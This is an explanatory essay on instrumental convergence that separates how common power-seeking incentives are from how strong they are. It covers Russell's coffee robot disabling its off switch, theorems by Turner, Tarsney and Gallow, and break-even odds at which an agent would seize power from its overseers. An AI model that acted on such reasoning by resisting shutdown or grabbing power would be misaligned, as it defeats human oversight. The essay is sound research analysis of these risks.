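# How many goals favour seeking power, and how much those goals gain by it

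## Two questions about an incentive: how common it is and how strong it is

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent values for their own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in papers of 2008 and 2012, and it has since become a premise in many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Those arguments run roughly as follows. Nobody knows exactly which goals a very capable AI system will end up with, but whatever they are, the system will probably serve them better with more power. It therefore has a reason to take power from people, and it may succeed if it is capable enough. The extreme case is a takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize control of the world.

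The premise is about how many goals give an agent a reason to seek power. A separate question is how much an agent with one of those goals would gain by seeking power, which affects whether it would actually do anything dangerous.

### Agents, goals and power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a distance runner whose final goal is to finish a marathon and whose instrumental goal is to buy new trainers.

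Theorists usually represent final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Since an action seldom leads to one outcome for certain, they weight each utility by its probability and add up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Suppose someone gives a sunny picnic a utility of 1, a wet picnic 0 and a museum visit 0.6. The picnic's expected utility equals the chance of sun, so this person should choose the picnic if that chance is above 60% and the museum if it is below. An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility is an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney notes that assuming an agent is a maximiser specifies how it reasons towards its ends, but not what those ends are. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments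 to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), points out that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real agent, including humans, can at best approximate it.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney defines it more exactly as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes, because agents often control only the odds. Survival is a form of power on this definition, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent can usually do much more. One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

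*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the standard list of convergent means. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist. It also has a reason to keep its goals as they are, because a later version of itself with different goals would work for something else. Better reasoning and more knowledge improve its decisions, better technology lets it do more with the same inputs, and matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project. An agent can pursue these means without having a special instinct for them. Bostrom observes that filing a tax return avoids trouble that would interfere with many human goals, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns.

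He also attaches conditions to most of the list. Agents that place no value on survival as such would still care about it "to some degree". An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom's illustration is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after fixing itself to a suitable rock. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology for the job or faces rivals of similar strength. But an agent with fairly unbounded goals, in a position to become the first superintelligence, would place a very high value on improving its own mind. The value of an item on the list can therefore vary greatly between agents.

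### The coffee errand

The field's best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. He writes that the robot will have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019) include his slogan, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a formal study of the problem, explains that a rational agent maximises expected utility and cannot achieve its objective once it is dead.

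Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gets a utility of 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. There is one chance in a thousand that somebody switches the robot off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.999. If it can disable the switch without any risk or loss of utility, its expected utility is 1, so it will disable the switch. It would do the same if the chance of interruption were one in a million. The calculation is the same for posting a letter or watering a plant, because nearly every errand goes slightly better if nobody can switch the robot off.

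Suppose the robot now has to fight a person to reach the switch, and is destroyed if it loses. If it wins 95% of such fights, it has a 95% chance of delivering the coffee by fighting first and a 99.9% chance by getting on with the errand, so it shouldn't fight. Complete security would raise its chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, so a fight would be worth starting only if the chance of winning were above 99.9%. The risk of failing to deliver the coffee is enough to deter the robot, even though it has no regard for the person.

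*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public exchange in which Russell describes a toy model. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some probability, "however small", of switching it off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button is then part of the optimal solution. Tony Zador replied that killing humans carries considerable risk, since they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell answered, correctly, that this changes the problem. But the change matters, because in the toy model pressing the button has no downside and always works, so even the smallest incentive is enough. The model proves that the incentive exists, but it doesn't support Russell's stronger remark, quoted in the same exchange, that the robot will kill whoever threatens it because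 "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". A maximiser counters a risk only when doing so lowers its expected reward by less than the risk does.

Yann LeCun, on Zador's side of the argument, went too far in the other direction when he called instrumental subgoals "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". The strength of an instrumental goal depends on the situation. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.1, and a fight that the robot wins half the time is worth 0.5. The robot now has good reason to fight, even though its final goal hasn't changed.

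### Prevalence and gain

The first of two measures, prevalence, is the fraction of goals, under a given way of counting, for which seeking power is the better choice. The way of counting has to be stated because nobody could list all possible goals and go through them. The threshold for "most" also varies. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* suggests applying the term to a strategy when at least 90% of utility functions seem to favour it, whereas Tarsney's main definition requires only that an agent with random goals be more likely to choose the option than its rival. Under either standard, a goal that slightly favours power counts as much as one that would justify risking everything for it.

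Even very common incentives have exceptions. Russell proposes building robots that are uncertain about what people want. When a person reaches for the off switch, such a robot learns that it is probably about to make a mistake, so it does better by leaving the switch intact.

Gain is how much better successful power-seeking serves a goal than the best benign alternative does. "Best benign alternative" is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for the option an agent likes most among those that involve no illegitimate seizure of power. For the coffee robot, it is carrying on with the errand. Comparing power with doing nothing instead can give a very different answer. In an example from *Instrumental convergence*, a traveller could reach San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. This may be worthwhile compared with staying at home, but it wastes $19,600 if another seller offers the same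 journey for $400. Because two agents' utilities share no common unit, the clearest sign of a large gain is how much an agent would risk or sacrifice to get it.

How common an incentive is and how strong it is can vary independently. Suppose there are a hundred goals, and outcomes are scored for each goal from 0, the worst at stake, to 1, the best. Prevalence is 100% whether every goal gains 0.001 from power or every goal gains 0.9. If only one goal gains 0.9 and the other ninety-nine gain nothing, prevalence is 1%, but an agent with that one goal has as much reason to seek power as it would if every goal gained 0.9. The same distinction applies to any means of achieving a goal, so the examples below include means other than power.

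| | Weak: the gain is small | Strong: the gain is large |
|---|---|---|
| **Common: most goals favour it** | Disabling the off switch during an errand that people will almost certainly allow to finish | Preventing a shutdown that would otherwise certainly come before any work had begun |
| **Rare: few goals favour it** | Keeping a kitchen stocked with green tea, for an agent that sets a slight extra value on people drinking it | Guarding one particular oak tree, for an agent that prizes that tree above almost anything else |

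The oak example comes from *Instrumental convergence*, which uses it to make a point about majorities. Someone who treasures the tree will not cut it down for wood, however many other utility functions would recommend it. Because an agent acts on its own goal, a low prevalence does not rule out that a particular AI system has one of the rare goals with a large gain. Nor does a high prevalence show that the typical system would give up much for power. The tea example comes from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which uses a slight overvaluing of green tea to illustrate a goal that differs from what people want but endangers no one.

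### What the incentive has to outweigh

An incentive that nearly all goals share determines behaviour only if it outweighs the expected loss from acting on it. In the earlier example of a hundred goals with a gain of 0.001 each, all hundred agents take power if they can do so without risk or sacrifice. None of them does if the odds are those of the fight for the switch, with a 95% chance of winning and ruin otherwise. The share of agents that seek power falls from 100% to zero, although their goals are the same. With a gain of 0.9 each, all hundred would still fight at those odds.

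Seeking power can have drawbacks besides the risk of failure. Grace gives the example of a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them. Resources to invest in better chess-playing would be useful in principle, but gathering them uses up the clock. An agent's own values can also give it reasons not to seek power. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the exchange with Russell, Francesca Rossi similarly suggested that designers can give a robot priorities under which coffee is never worth a human life. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective. Whether AI systems will have values that count against seizing power depends on how people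 train them, and convergence by itself does not settle it.

A weak incentive can also be harmful, because power can become easier to gain. Bostrom argues that once self-replicating space probes exist, an agent could settle much of the observable universe with a single successful launch, and that this could be worth doing even if the extra resources had only marginal value to it. A capable enough agent might similarly find it easy to gain power over people. Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximisers to find near-absolute power tempting unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large drawbacks. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

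He has not calculated how probable it is that such an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and the consequences of failure are severe, which he thinks would be the most interesting calculation of all. It would require both how many goals favour seeking power and how much those goals gain by it, in order to estimate how often the gain outweighs the drawbacks, the risk of failure and the attractions of a peaceful alternative.

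## What results about "most goals" count

Researchers have proposed several rules for counting goals and used them to prove that, in simplified settings, many goals favour seeking power. The resulting figures measure how common such goals are and give very little information about how much those goals gain by it, although some of the terms used to describe the figures suggest otherwise.

### Shuffling the rewards

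*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding them. In this model, an agent takes actions that move it between states, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible.

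To define "most reward functions", they take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. The resulting variants form the function's orbit. An action is better for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many variants strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. This method avoids having to estimate how probable any particular reward function is, because the result holds within each orbit separately.

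Consider an agent that can take some candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. It cares only about which of the three it ends up with, and values them at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The fifth column of the table shows how much the agent gains by waiting under each of the six possible orders.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Better choice | Gain from waiting | Gain if the values are 10, 9.99 and 9.98 |
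|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Take the candy | −5 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Take the candy | −5 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait | +5 | +0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait | +5 | +0.01 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait | +10 | +0.02 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait | +10 | +0.02 |

Waiting is better in four of the six cases, or 2/3. The fraction is the same for any three different values. Whenever candy is strictly best, swapping its value with the chocolate's produces a variant that favours waiting, and swapping it with the hug's produces another. At least twice as many variants therefore favour waiting as favour candy. If some values are equal, waiting is still at least as good as candy in at least 2/3 of the variants.

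The last column repeats the calculation for a goal that hardly distinguishes between the endings, assuming that each goal assigns 10 to the best ending and 0 to ending up with nothing, so that the two share a scale. The count is again four to two, but every gain and loss is 500 times smaller. The shuffling method treats the two goals as equally good evidence of convergence.

Turner and colleagues prove that the swapping argument works much more generally. Under some technical conditions, it applies whenever the possibilities one action leaves open include a copy of those another leaves open, with different states playing the same roles. The most important case for AI risk is shutdown, which the model usually represents as a state the agent can never leave, whereas an agent that keeps running has many states to end up in. In Pac-Man, one move may lead straight into a ghost while the others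 leave thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions then favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

### More options produce a larger majority

The vote becomes more lopsided as the number of options grows. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that if n different shuffles each turn a preference for the smaller set of options into a preference for the larger one, without producing the same variant twice, at least n times as many variants favour the larger set. Leaving ties aside, this gives a simple rule:

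share of variants favouring the larger set ≥ n / (n + 1)

With one option against two, the share is 2/3, as in the candy example. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has five possible first moves, one of which is down. If an agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward, at least 4/5 of the variants favour a move other than down. If survival left an agent 10^53 things to do and death left only one, survival would be the better choice for at least 10^53/(10^53 + 1) of the variants, which is all but about one in 10^53.

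Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes this work as putting a lower bound on "the strength of power-seeking tendencies". The theorem bounds the proportion of settings under which an agent seeks power. It is reasonable to call that proportion the strength of a statistical tendency, but readers can easily mistake it for the strength of each agent's motive.

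Turner and colleagues have themselves constructed a case in which counting goals and adding up their gains give different answers. It depends on their definition of power, which differs from the one used so far because it measures how well an agent could do, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. The discount rate γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent is extremely patient, a dead end has a power of 1/2, a state that leads to a choice of two permanent endings has 2/3, and one that leads to three has 3/4.

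In one constructed case, one route leads directly to two endings, and a second route leads to the same two by a detour and also to a third. The second route offers more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal for only the third of goals that rank the extra ending first. For all other goals, it only delays the ending they favour. A very patient agent with one of those goals loses almost nothing by the delay, while an agent that ranks the extra ending first may gain a great deal by taking the second route.

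### Agents that settle for nearly the best

The original proofs assume perfectly optimal agents, which no real system is. Turner's thesis relaxes this assumption to policies that, from every state, come within some margin ε of the best achievable average reward. He shows that the strict-majority result still holds if ε is small enough, but warns that ε "may be extremely small" and that the result therefore doesn't seem very interesting in practice. If ε is as large as the whole range of possible rewards, every policy counts as good enough.

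This caveat is about the size of the gain. An agent with a margin of 0.05 ignores any smaller advantage. If it values the three endings at 10, 5 and 0, it chooses exactly as a perfect optimiser would. If it values them at 10, 9.99 and 9.98, the candy is good enough under all six ways of assigning these values to the endings, and the agent may never wait. The largest margin at which convergence still holds depends on how much the better option gains, and a theorem about majorities sets no minimum for that gain.

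Turner and Tadepalli avoid the problem by not assuming optimality. They study any decision procedure, from careful planning to trial-and-error learning, that takes an adjustable setting as an input. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever its setting leads it to choose from the smaller set of options, some shuffle of that setting would lead it to choose from the larger one. One of their example procedures has a dial numbered from 1 to 6, and it chooses death at 1 and survival at every other number. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

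This extends the result to agents that are far from optimal. But the extension requires the agent's decision procedure to be retargetable, which can depend on how much the agent gains by waiting. For example, an agent might take the candy unless waiting would gain it at least 1. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, shuffling these values among them can change its choice. If they are worth 10, 9.99 and 9.98, no shuffle can, so the procedure isn't retargetable for that goal and the majority disappears. Such inertia is common in people and may well be common in trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained system may not pursue the reward it was trained on, so counting reward functions is at best an indirect way to count goals.

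### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

Tarsney uses a more general model in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and the agent has a utility function over those outcomes. He calls a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from. Instead of an orbit, he considers an agent with randomly generated goals. He assumes only three things about how they are generated: shuffling a utility function's values among outcomes gives an equally likely function, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

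He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. Having more power, for example, is a weakly convergent goal if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power as the option with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more power, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. His first four propositions apply these grades to four ways of understanding "more power".

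Proposition 1 concerns an agent that keeps every lottery it already had and acquires some new ones. More power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose one café sells tea and coffee, and another sells tea, coffee and juice. Customers who like juice best go to the second café. The rest are indifferent between the two and, on Tarsney's assumptions, toss a coin. If nobody likes two drinks equally, the second café gets a third of the customers because of the juice and another third through the coin tosses. So two thirds of the customers choose the larger menu, but only half of those benefit from it.

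Proposition 2 has the more demanding condition that the old lotteries lie in the interior of the new set, which means that the agent's abilities have expanded in every direction. For example, suppose a fairground stall lets visitors name one of three prizes, then gives them a 50% chance of winning it and a 25% chance of winning each of the others. A rival stall raises the chance of the named prize to 60% and lowers the chance of each of the others to 20%. Every visitor who prefers one prize to another will choose the rival stall. Having more power in this sense is absolutely convergent, and Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to providing it.

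Under Proposition 3, one set of lotteries counts as larger than another if it contains a copy of the other with the outcomes relabelled, plus at least one more lottery. This gives only weak convergence. In Tarsney's example, going up yields outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, which give A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more options, but C is equally likely in every lottery, so agents that prefer A to B go up and agents that prefer B to A go down. A random agent is equally likely to do either.

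Proposition 4 combines relabelling with the interior condition and restores strict convergence, though not absolute convergence. Tarsney illustrates the exception with an agent that can either choose freely between outcomes A and B or accept a coin toss between C and D. Most random agents prefer the free choice, but one that likes both C and D better than A and B will take the coin toss. The share that prefers the free choice depends on how the utilities are randomly generated. If each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the share is 17/24, or about 71%.

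### Certain to want more, but how much more?

Absolute convergence is the strongest of these results, and it seems to be about motivation. Tarsney correctly points out that an agent will accept some risk to get more power in the interior sense, with the necessary condition that the risk is "small enough". This goes beyond counting goals, since it shows that every one of them has a positive gain.

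To see how small that can be, suppose that switching to the rival stall brings a probability p of ending up with a bad outcome instead. An expected-utility maximiser will switch if

p < (U_more − U_less) / (U_more − U_bad)

where the three terms are its expected utilities with more power, with less power and in the bad outcome. Take a visitor who values one prize at 1 and the other two at 0, and let the bad outcome be one of the worthless prizes. The first stall is worth 0.5 and the rival 0.6, so the visitor will accept a risk of up to 1/6, or about 17%. If the rival raises the chance of the named prize only to 50.1%, the acceptable risk falls to 0.2%. At 50.0001% it is about two in a million. In all three cases Proposition 2 holds and every visitor with a preference goes to the rival when the switch is free.

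The condition on Proposition 2 guarantees only that the numerator of the fraction is positive. Prevalence can therefore be as high as possible even when the incentive is arbitrarily weak.

Tarsney acknowledges other limits. Real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option seldom contains everything that another offers, and he proves in a fifth proposition that some pairs of options can't be ranked by power unless we know more about the agent's goals. He also leaves out agents with preferences about their own actions. If an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, nothing could be absolutely convergent. He thinks weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it.

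### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from similar ignorance about an agent's desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent and uses "world" to mean any way things could turn out, for all the agent knows. The agent's desires assign each world a number, which is drawn at random. Every world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

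Gallow's worlds also include what the agent did to bring them about. Winning a prize at one stall and winning the same prize at a rival stall are different worlds, and the agent may like one much more than the other. He defends this by saying that real agents can care about how they bring about an outcome. An agent that most wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take over humanity's resources.

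With this set-up, most of the convergence disappears from one-off decisions. For any two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour the first as the second. With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to come out on top, and here Gallow finds his first bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the expected utility of an act varies across possible agents in proportion to

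√(sum over worlds of the squared probability of each world, given the act)

If the utilities of different worlds vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. When an act could lead to many worlds, their good and bad features tend to average out, so an act with a certain result is more often the agent's favourite, and also more often its least favourite. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33% each if there were no bias. He also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) probability of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

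The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will certainly lead it to choose A. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep them, because it can then pick the better of two worlds instead of getting only one. If the numbers for the three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, by the same reasoning as in the candy example.

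The third bias he describes is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose among the others tomorrow. It will wait if the best of the others is better than today's prize. With ten prizes, their values again drawn from a single distribution, it will wait nine times out of ten. This closely matches Turner and Tadepalli's rule and shows that the bias can be large.

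Gallow finds a general bias towards only one of the means on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals, and none towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. He gives an example in which having more choices later conflicts with survival. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with pulling the trigger than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that commits to a whole plan in advance is much more likely to pull it.

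Gallow and Tarsney disagree mainly about what goals are like. In Gallow's model, an agent's preferences about how it gets something vary as widely as its preferences about what it gets, and these random preferences can outweigh the advantage of better odds. That seems too strong for an agent built to produce results, which would presumably care far more about what it gets than how it gets it. Tarsney's model goes to the other extreme and leaves out preferences about how entirely. How common power-seeking is among real agents would depend on where they fall between the two models, which no theorem can establish.

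Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". If asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but he is very unlikely to pick either. Even if an agent were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be very unlikely to do either.

### From a count to a prediction

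Turner and colleagues show that, in many environments, an optimal agent with no human-like instincts will avoid shutdown under most shufflings of whatever reward it has. This counts against the sceptics' objection that only an AI system with such instincts would resist shutdown or want control. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but knows that it can keep itself running without giving anything up, should bet that it will.

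The odds of that bet depend on all shufflings being equally likely, which nobody believes of real systems. Turner and colleagues note that designers are more likely to specify some variants than others and usually try to specify good ones, but that variants without a harmful incentive may still be hard to find. Gallow similarly observes that training an agent for a task could make it more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

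The bet also depends on power having no downside. Suppose the agent choosing between candy now and a choice of chocolate or a hug later runs a 1% risk of ending up with nothing if it waits. Without that risk, four of the six possible orders of the three endings favour waiting. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, those four still do, because waiting for the best ending is worth 9.9 and the candy is worth at most 5. If they are worth 10, 9.99 and 9.98, none of the six does, because waiting is worth at most 9.9 and the candy is worth at least 9.98.

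## Measuring how much a goal gains from power

Whether a 1% risk deters an agent from waiting for chocolate depends on how much more it values some endings than others. Goals in the candy example could be compared only because each gave 10 to the best ending and 0 to ending up with nothing. Real goals have no such shared scale, so measuring gains requires choosing one, while counting majorities does not.

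### Why gains have no common unit

Many different utility functions describe the same agent. If we multiply all its utilities by ten, or add seven to each, the agent still prefers the same options at the same odds. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. But a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C on either scale.

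This freedom causes trouble when we average over goals. Suppose one goal gains 1 from a seizure of power and another loses 2. The average is a loss of 0.5, so power seems to be bad for the typical goal. If we multiply the first goal's utilities by ten, its gain becomes 10 and the average is now a gain of 4, although both goals still rank the options as before. Counting the goals that favour power avoids this problem because it depends only on which option ranks higher under each goal, and the choice of unit doesn't affect that.

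Some goals do suggest a unit for measuring the gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers an agent whose only objective is to make some event happen. If the event is worth 1 and its absence 0, the agent's expected utility is its probability of success, so its gains can be measured in percentage points. To find the instrumental value of an action, the paper compares two plans that start from the same situation, differ in their first action and then follow the same rule. This comparison is needed because successful attempts may pass through a certain state more often than unsuccessful ones even if reaching it doesn't help. Thriving companies may tend to have large offices, for example, but renting one won't make a struggling company thrive.

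Most goals can be achieved to different degrees, so measuring how much they gain from power requires a scale. A common choice is to set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The size of the gain then depends on which outcomes are included. If power is worth 1, the best benign alternative 0.5 and the worst outcome 0, the gain is 0.5. Adding an outcome worth −9 and rescaling so that it sits at 0 raises the benign alternative to 0.95 and shrinks the gain to 0.05, even if the new outcome has no chance of occurring.

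### POWER as an average size

POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, averages how well an agent could do over many goals, so it measures the size of an advantage. Its scale depends on the distribution of reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a goal whose rewards all lie between 0.50 and 0.51 hardly affects differences in POWER. Stretching those rewards to fill the range from 0 to 1 wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, but it would give the goal a much larger effect on those differences.

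The distribution also determines which states are powerful. If its only reward function values being shut down and nothing else, shutdown has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues note this problem and address it by shuffling the whole distribution among the states. They prove that, under most of the shuffled versions, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as a state with fewer. This makes the conclusion less dependent on the distribution, but the result is again a count and doesn't show how much more POWER the state with more options has.

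*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) distinguishes comparisons of power that require an assumption about the agent's goals from those that don't. If one position allows every future that another allows, it is at least as good for every utility function. But a rich person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel each have an advantage the other lacks, so ranking them requires a further input, such as a utility function. POWER provides that input by averaging over an assumed distribution of goals.

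The numbers are still informative once we accept a distribution. When rewards are uniform, an extremely patient agent choosing among n permanent endings has a POWER of n/(n + 1). Adding a third ending therefore raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, an average gain of 1/12. Only the goals that rank the new ending first gain anything. They make up one third of all goals and gain 1/4 on average. Each further ending adds less than the one before, and the hundred-and-first adds only about 0.0001.

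One of the paper's lesser-known results limits the size of the advantage directly. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in a single step, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

difference in POWER ≤ (c − b) × (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount rate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent loses very little by being in a weaker position if it can leave at any time. Large differences in POWER require something that is slow or impossible to undo.

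POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Some way of filling in a lottery ticket would win, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has five endings, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. One that has learned to reach the three easy endings gets 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five gets 5/6. The two hidden endings increase the agent's POWER, but the agent gains nothing from them until it finds them.

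The main drawback of POWER for predicting a seizure of power is that it measures how good a position is once the agent is in it, and leaves out the risk of failing to reach it. It also doesn't distinguish between taking power from people and becoming more capable of helping them. As Thorstad points out, an agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

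### The break-even chance

A better measure for this purpose is the lowest probability of success at which an agent would attempt a seizure. Let S be the value, for one goal, of a successful seizure, B the value of the best benign alternative and F the value of a failed attempt. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, its expected utility is qS + (1 − q)F. An expected-utility maximiser prefers the attempt when

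qS + (1 − q)F > B

Subtracting F from both sides gives q(S − F) > B − F. As long as success is better than failure, we can divide by S − F:

q > (B − F) / (S − F)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. The lower it is, the stronger the incentive. For the coffee robot, the break-even chance is 99.9% when the chance of interruption is 0.1%, and 10% when the chance of interruption is 90%.

Changing the scale makes no difference. If we multiply every utility by a positive number c and add d, the break-even chance becomes

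(cB + d − cF − d) / (cS + d − cF − d) = c(B − F) / c(S − F)

The c's and d's cancel, so the result describes how the agent would gamble and doesn't depend on the numbers we use to describe its goal. We can therefore compare a stamp collector's break-even chance with a conservationist's, or average the two, without deciding whether stamps matter as much as conservation. We still have to decide which goals to include in the average and how much weight to give each.

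Subtracting the break-even chance from 1 gives the highest acceptable risk of failure, (S − B) / (S − F), which is the same fraction as for the visitor choosing between fairground stalls. The numerator is the gain and the denominator is everything at stake between success and failure. The same gain can therefore be a strong incentive or a weak one, depending on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose success is worth 10 and the benign alternative 9, so the gain is always 1:

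| What a failed attempt leads to | Value of failure | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes back to work as if nothing had happened | 9 | 0% |
| It goes back to work under tighter restrictions | 8 | 50% |
| Its overseers shut it down | 0 | 90% |
| Its overseers replace it with a system that works against its goal | −90 | 99% |

A break-even chance of 0% means that any chance of success is enough. Shutdown also needn't be worth 0 for every goal. An agent that wants a disease to disappear may lose little by being shut down if medical researchers will carry on without it, while an agent that wants to be the one to cure it would lose everything.

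### One model, from prevalence to risk

Both measures are easy to calculate in a toy model. An agent can reach k outcomes by benign means and would choose the best of them. If it seizes power, it can choose the best of m other outcomes instead. For each goal, the utility of every outcome is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A failed attempt to seize power has a utility of 0. These assumptions are only for illustration, although Tarsney mentions that exact probabilities could be calculated with the same distribution of utilities.

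If the seizure can't fail, the agent favours it whenever its favourite outcome is one that requires power. All k + m outcomes are equally likely to be the favourite, so

prevalence without risk = m / (k + m)

This is Turner and Tadepalli's rule n/(n + 1), with n equal to m/k.

To find the average gain, think of the k benign utilities as points scattered at random on a line from 0 to 1. They divide the line into k + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. The highest point is therefore one gap short of 1 on average, at k/(k + 1). The best of the m outcomes that require power is worth m/(m + 1) on average, by the same reasoning, so

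average gain = m/(m + 1) − k/(k + 1)

This average includes the few goals that lose by seizing power.

Now let the attempt succeed with probability q. It is worth qS, so the agent makes it if all k benign outcomes are worth less than qS. One outcome is worth less than qS with probability qS, and all k are with probability (qS)^k, which equals q^k × S^k. If q is 1, the average of this quantity over all goals has to be the prevalence without risk, so the average of S^k is m/(k + m). It follows that

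prevalence at success chance q = q^k × m / (k + m)

The table applies these formulas to three agents, each of which can reach 99 times as many outcomes through power as through benign means. The last column gives the median break-even chance among the goals that favour a risk-free seizure.

| Benign outcomes (k) | Outcomes with power (m) | Prevalence without risk | Average gain | Prevalence at a 99% chance of success | Prevalence at a 90% chance of success | Median break-even chance |
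|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99% | 0.49 | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| 10 | 990 | 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99% | 0.01 | 36% | 0.003% | 99.3% |

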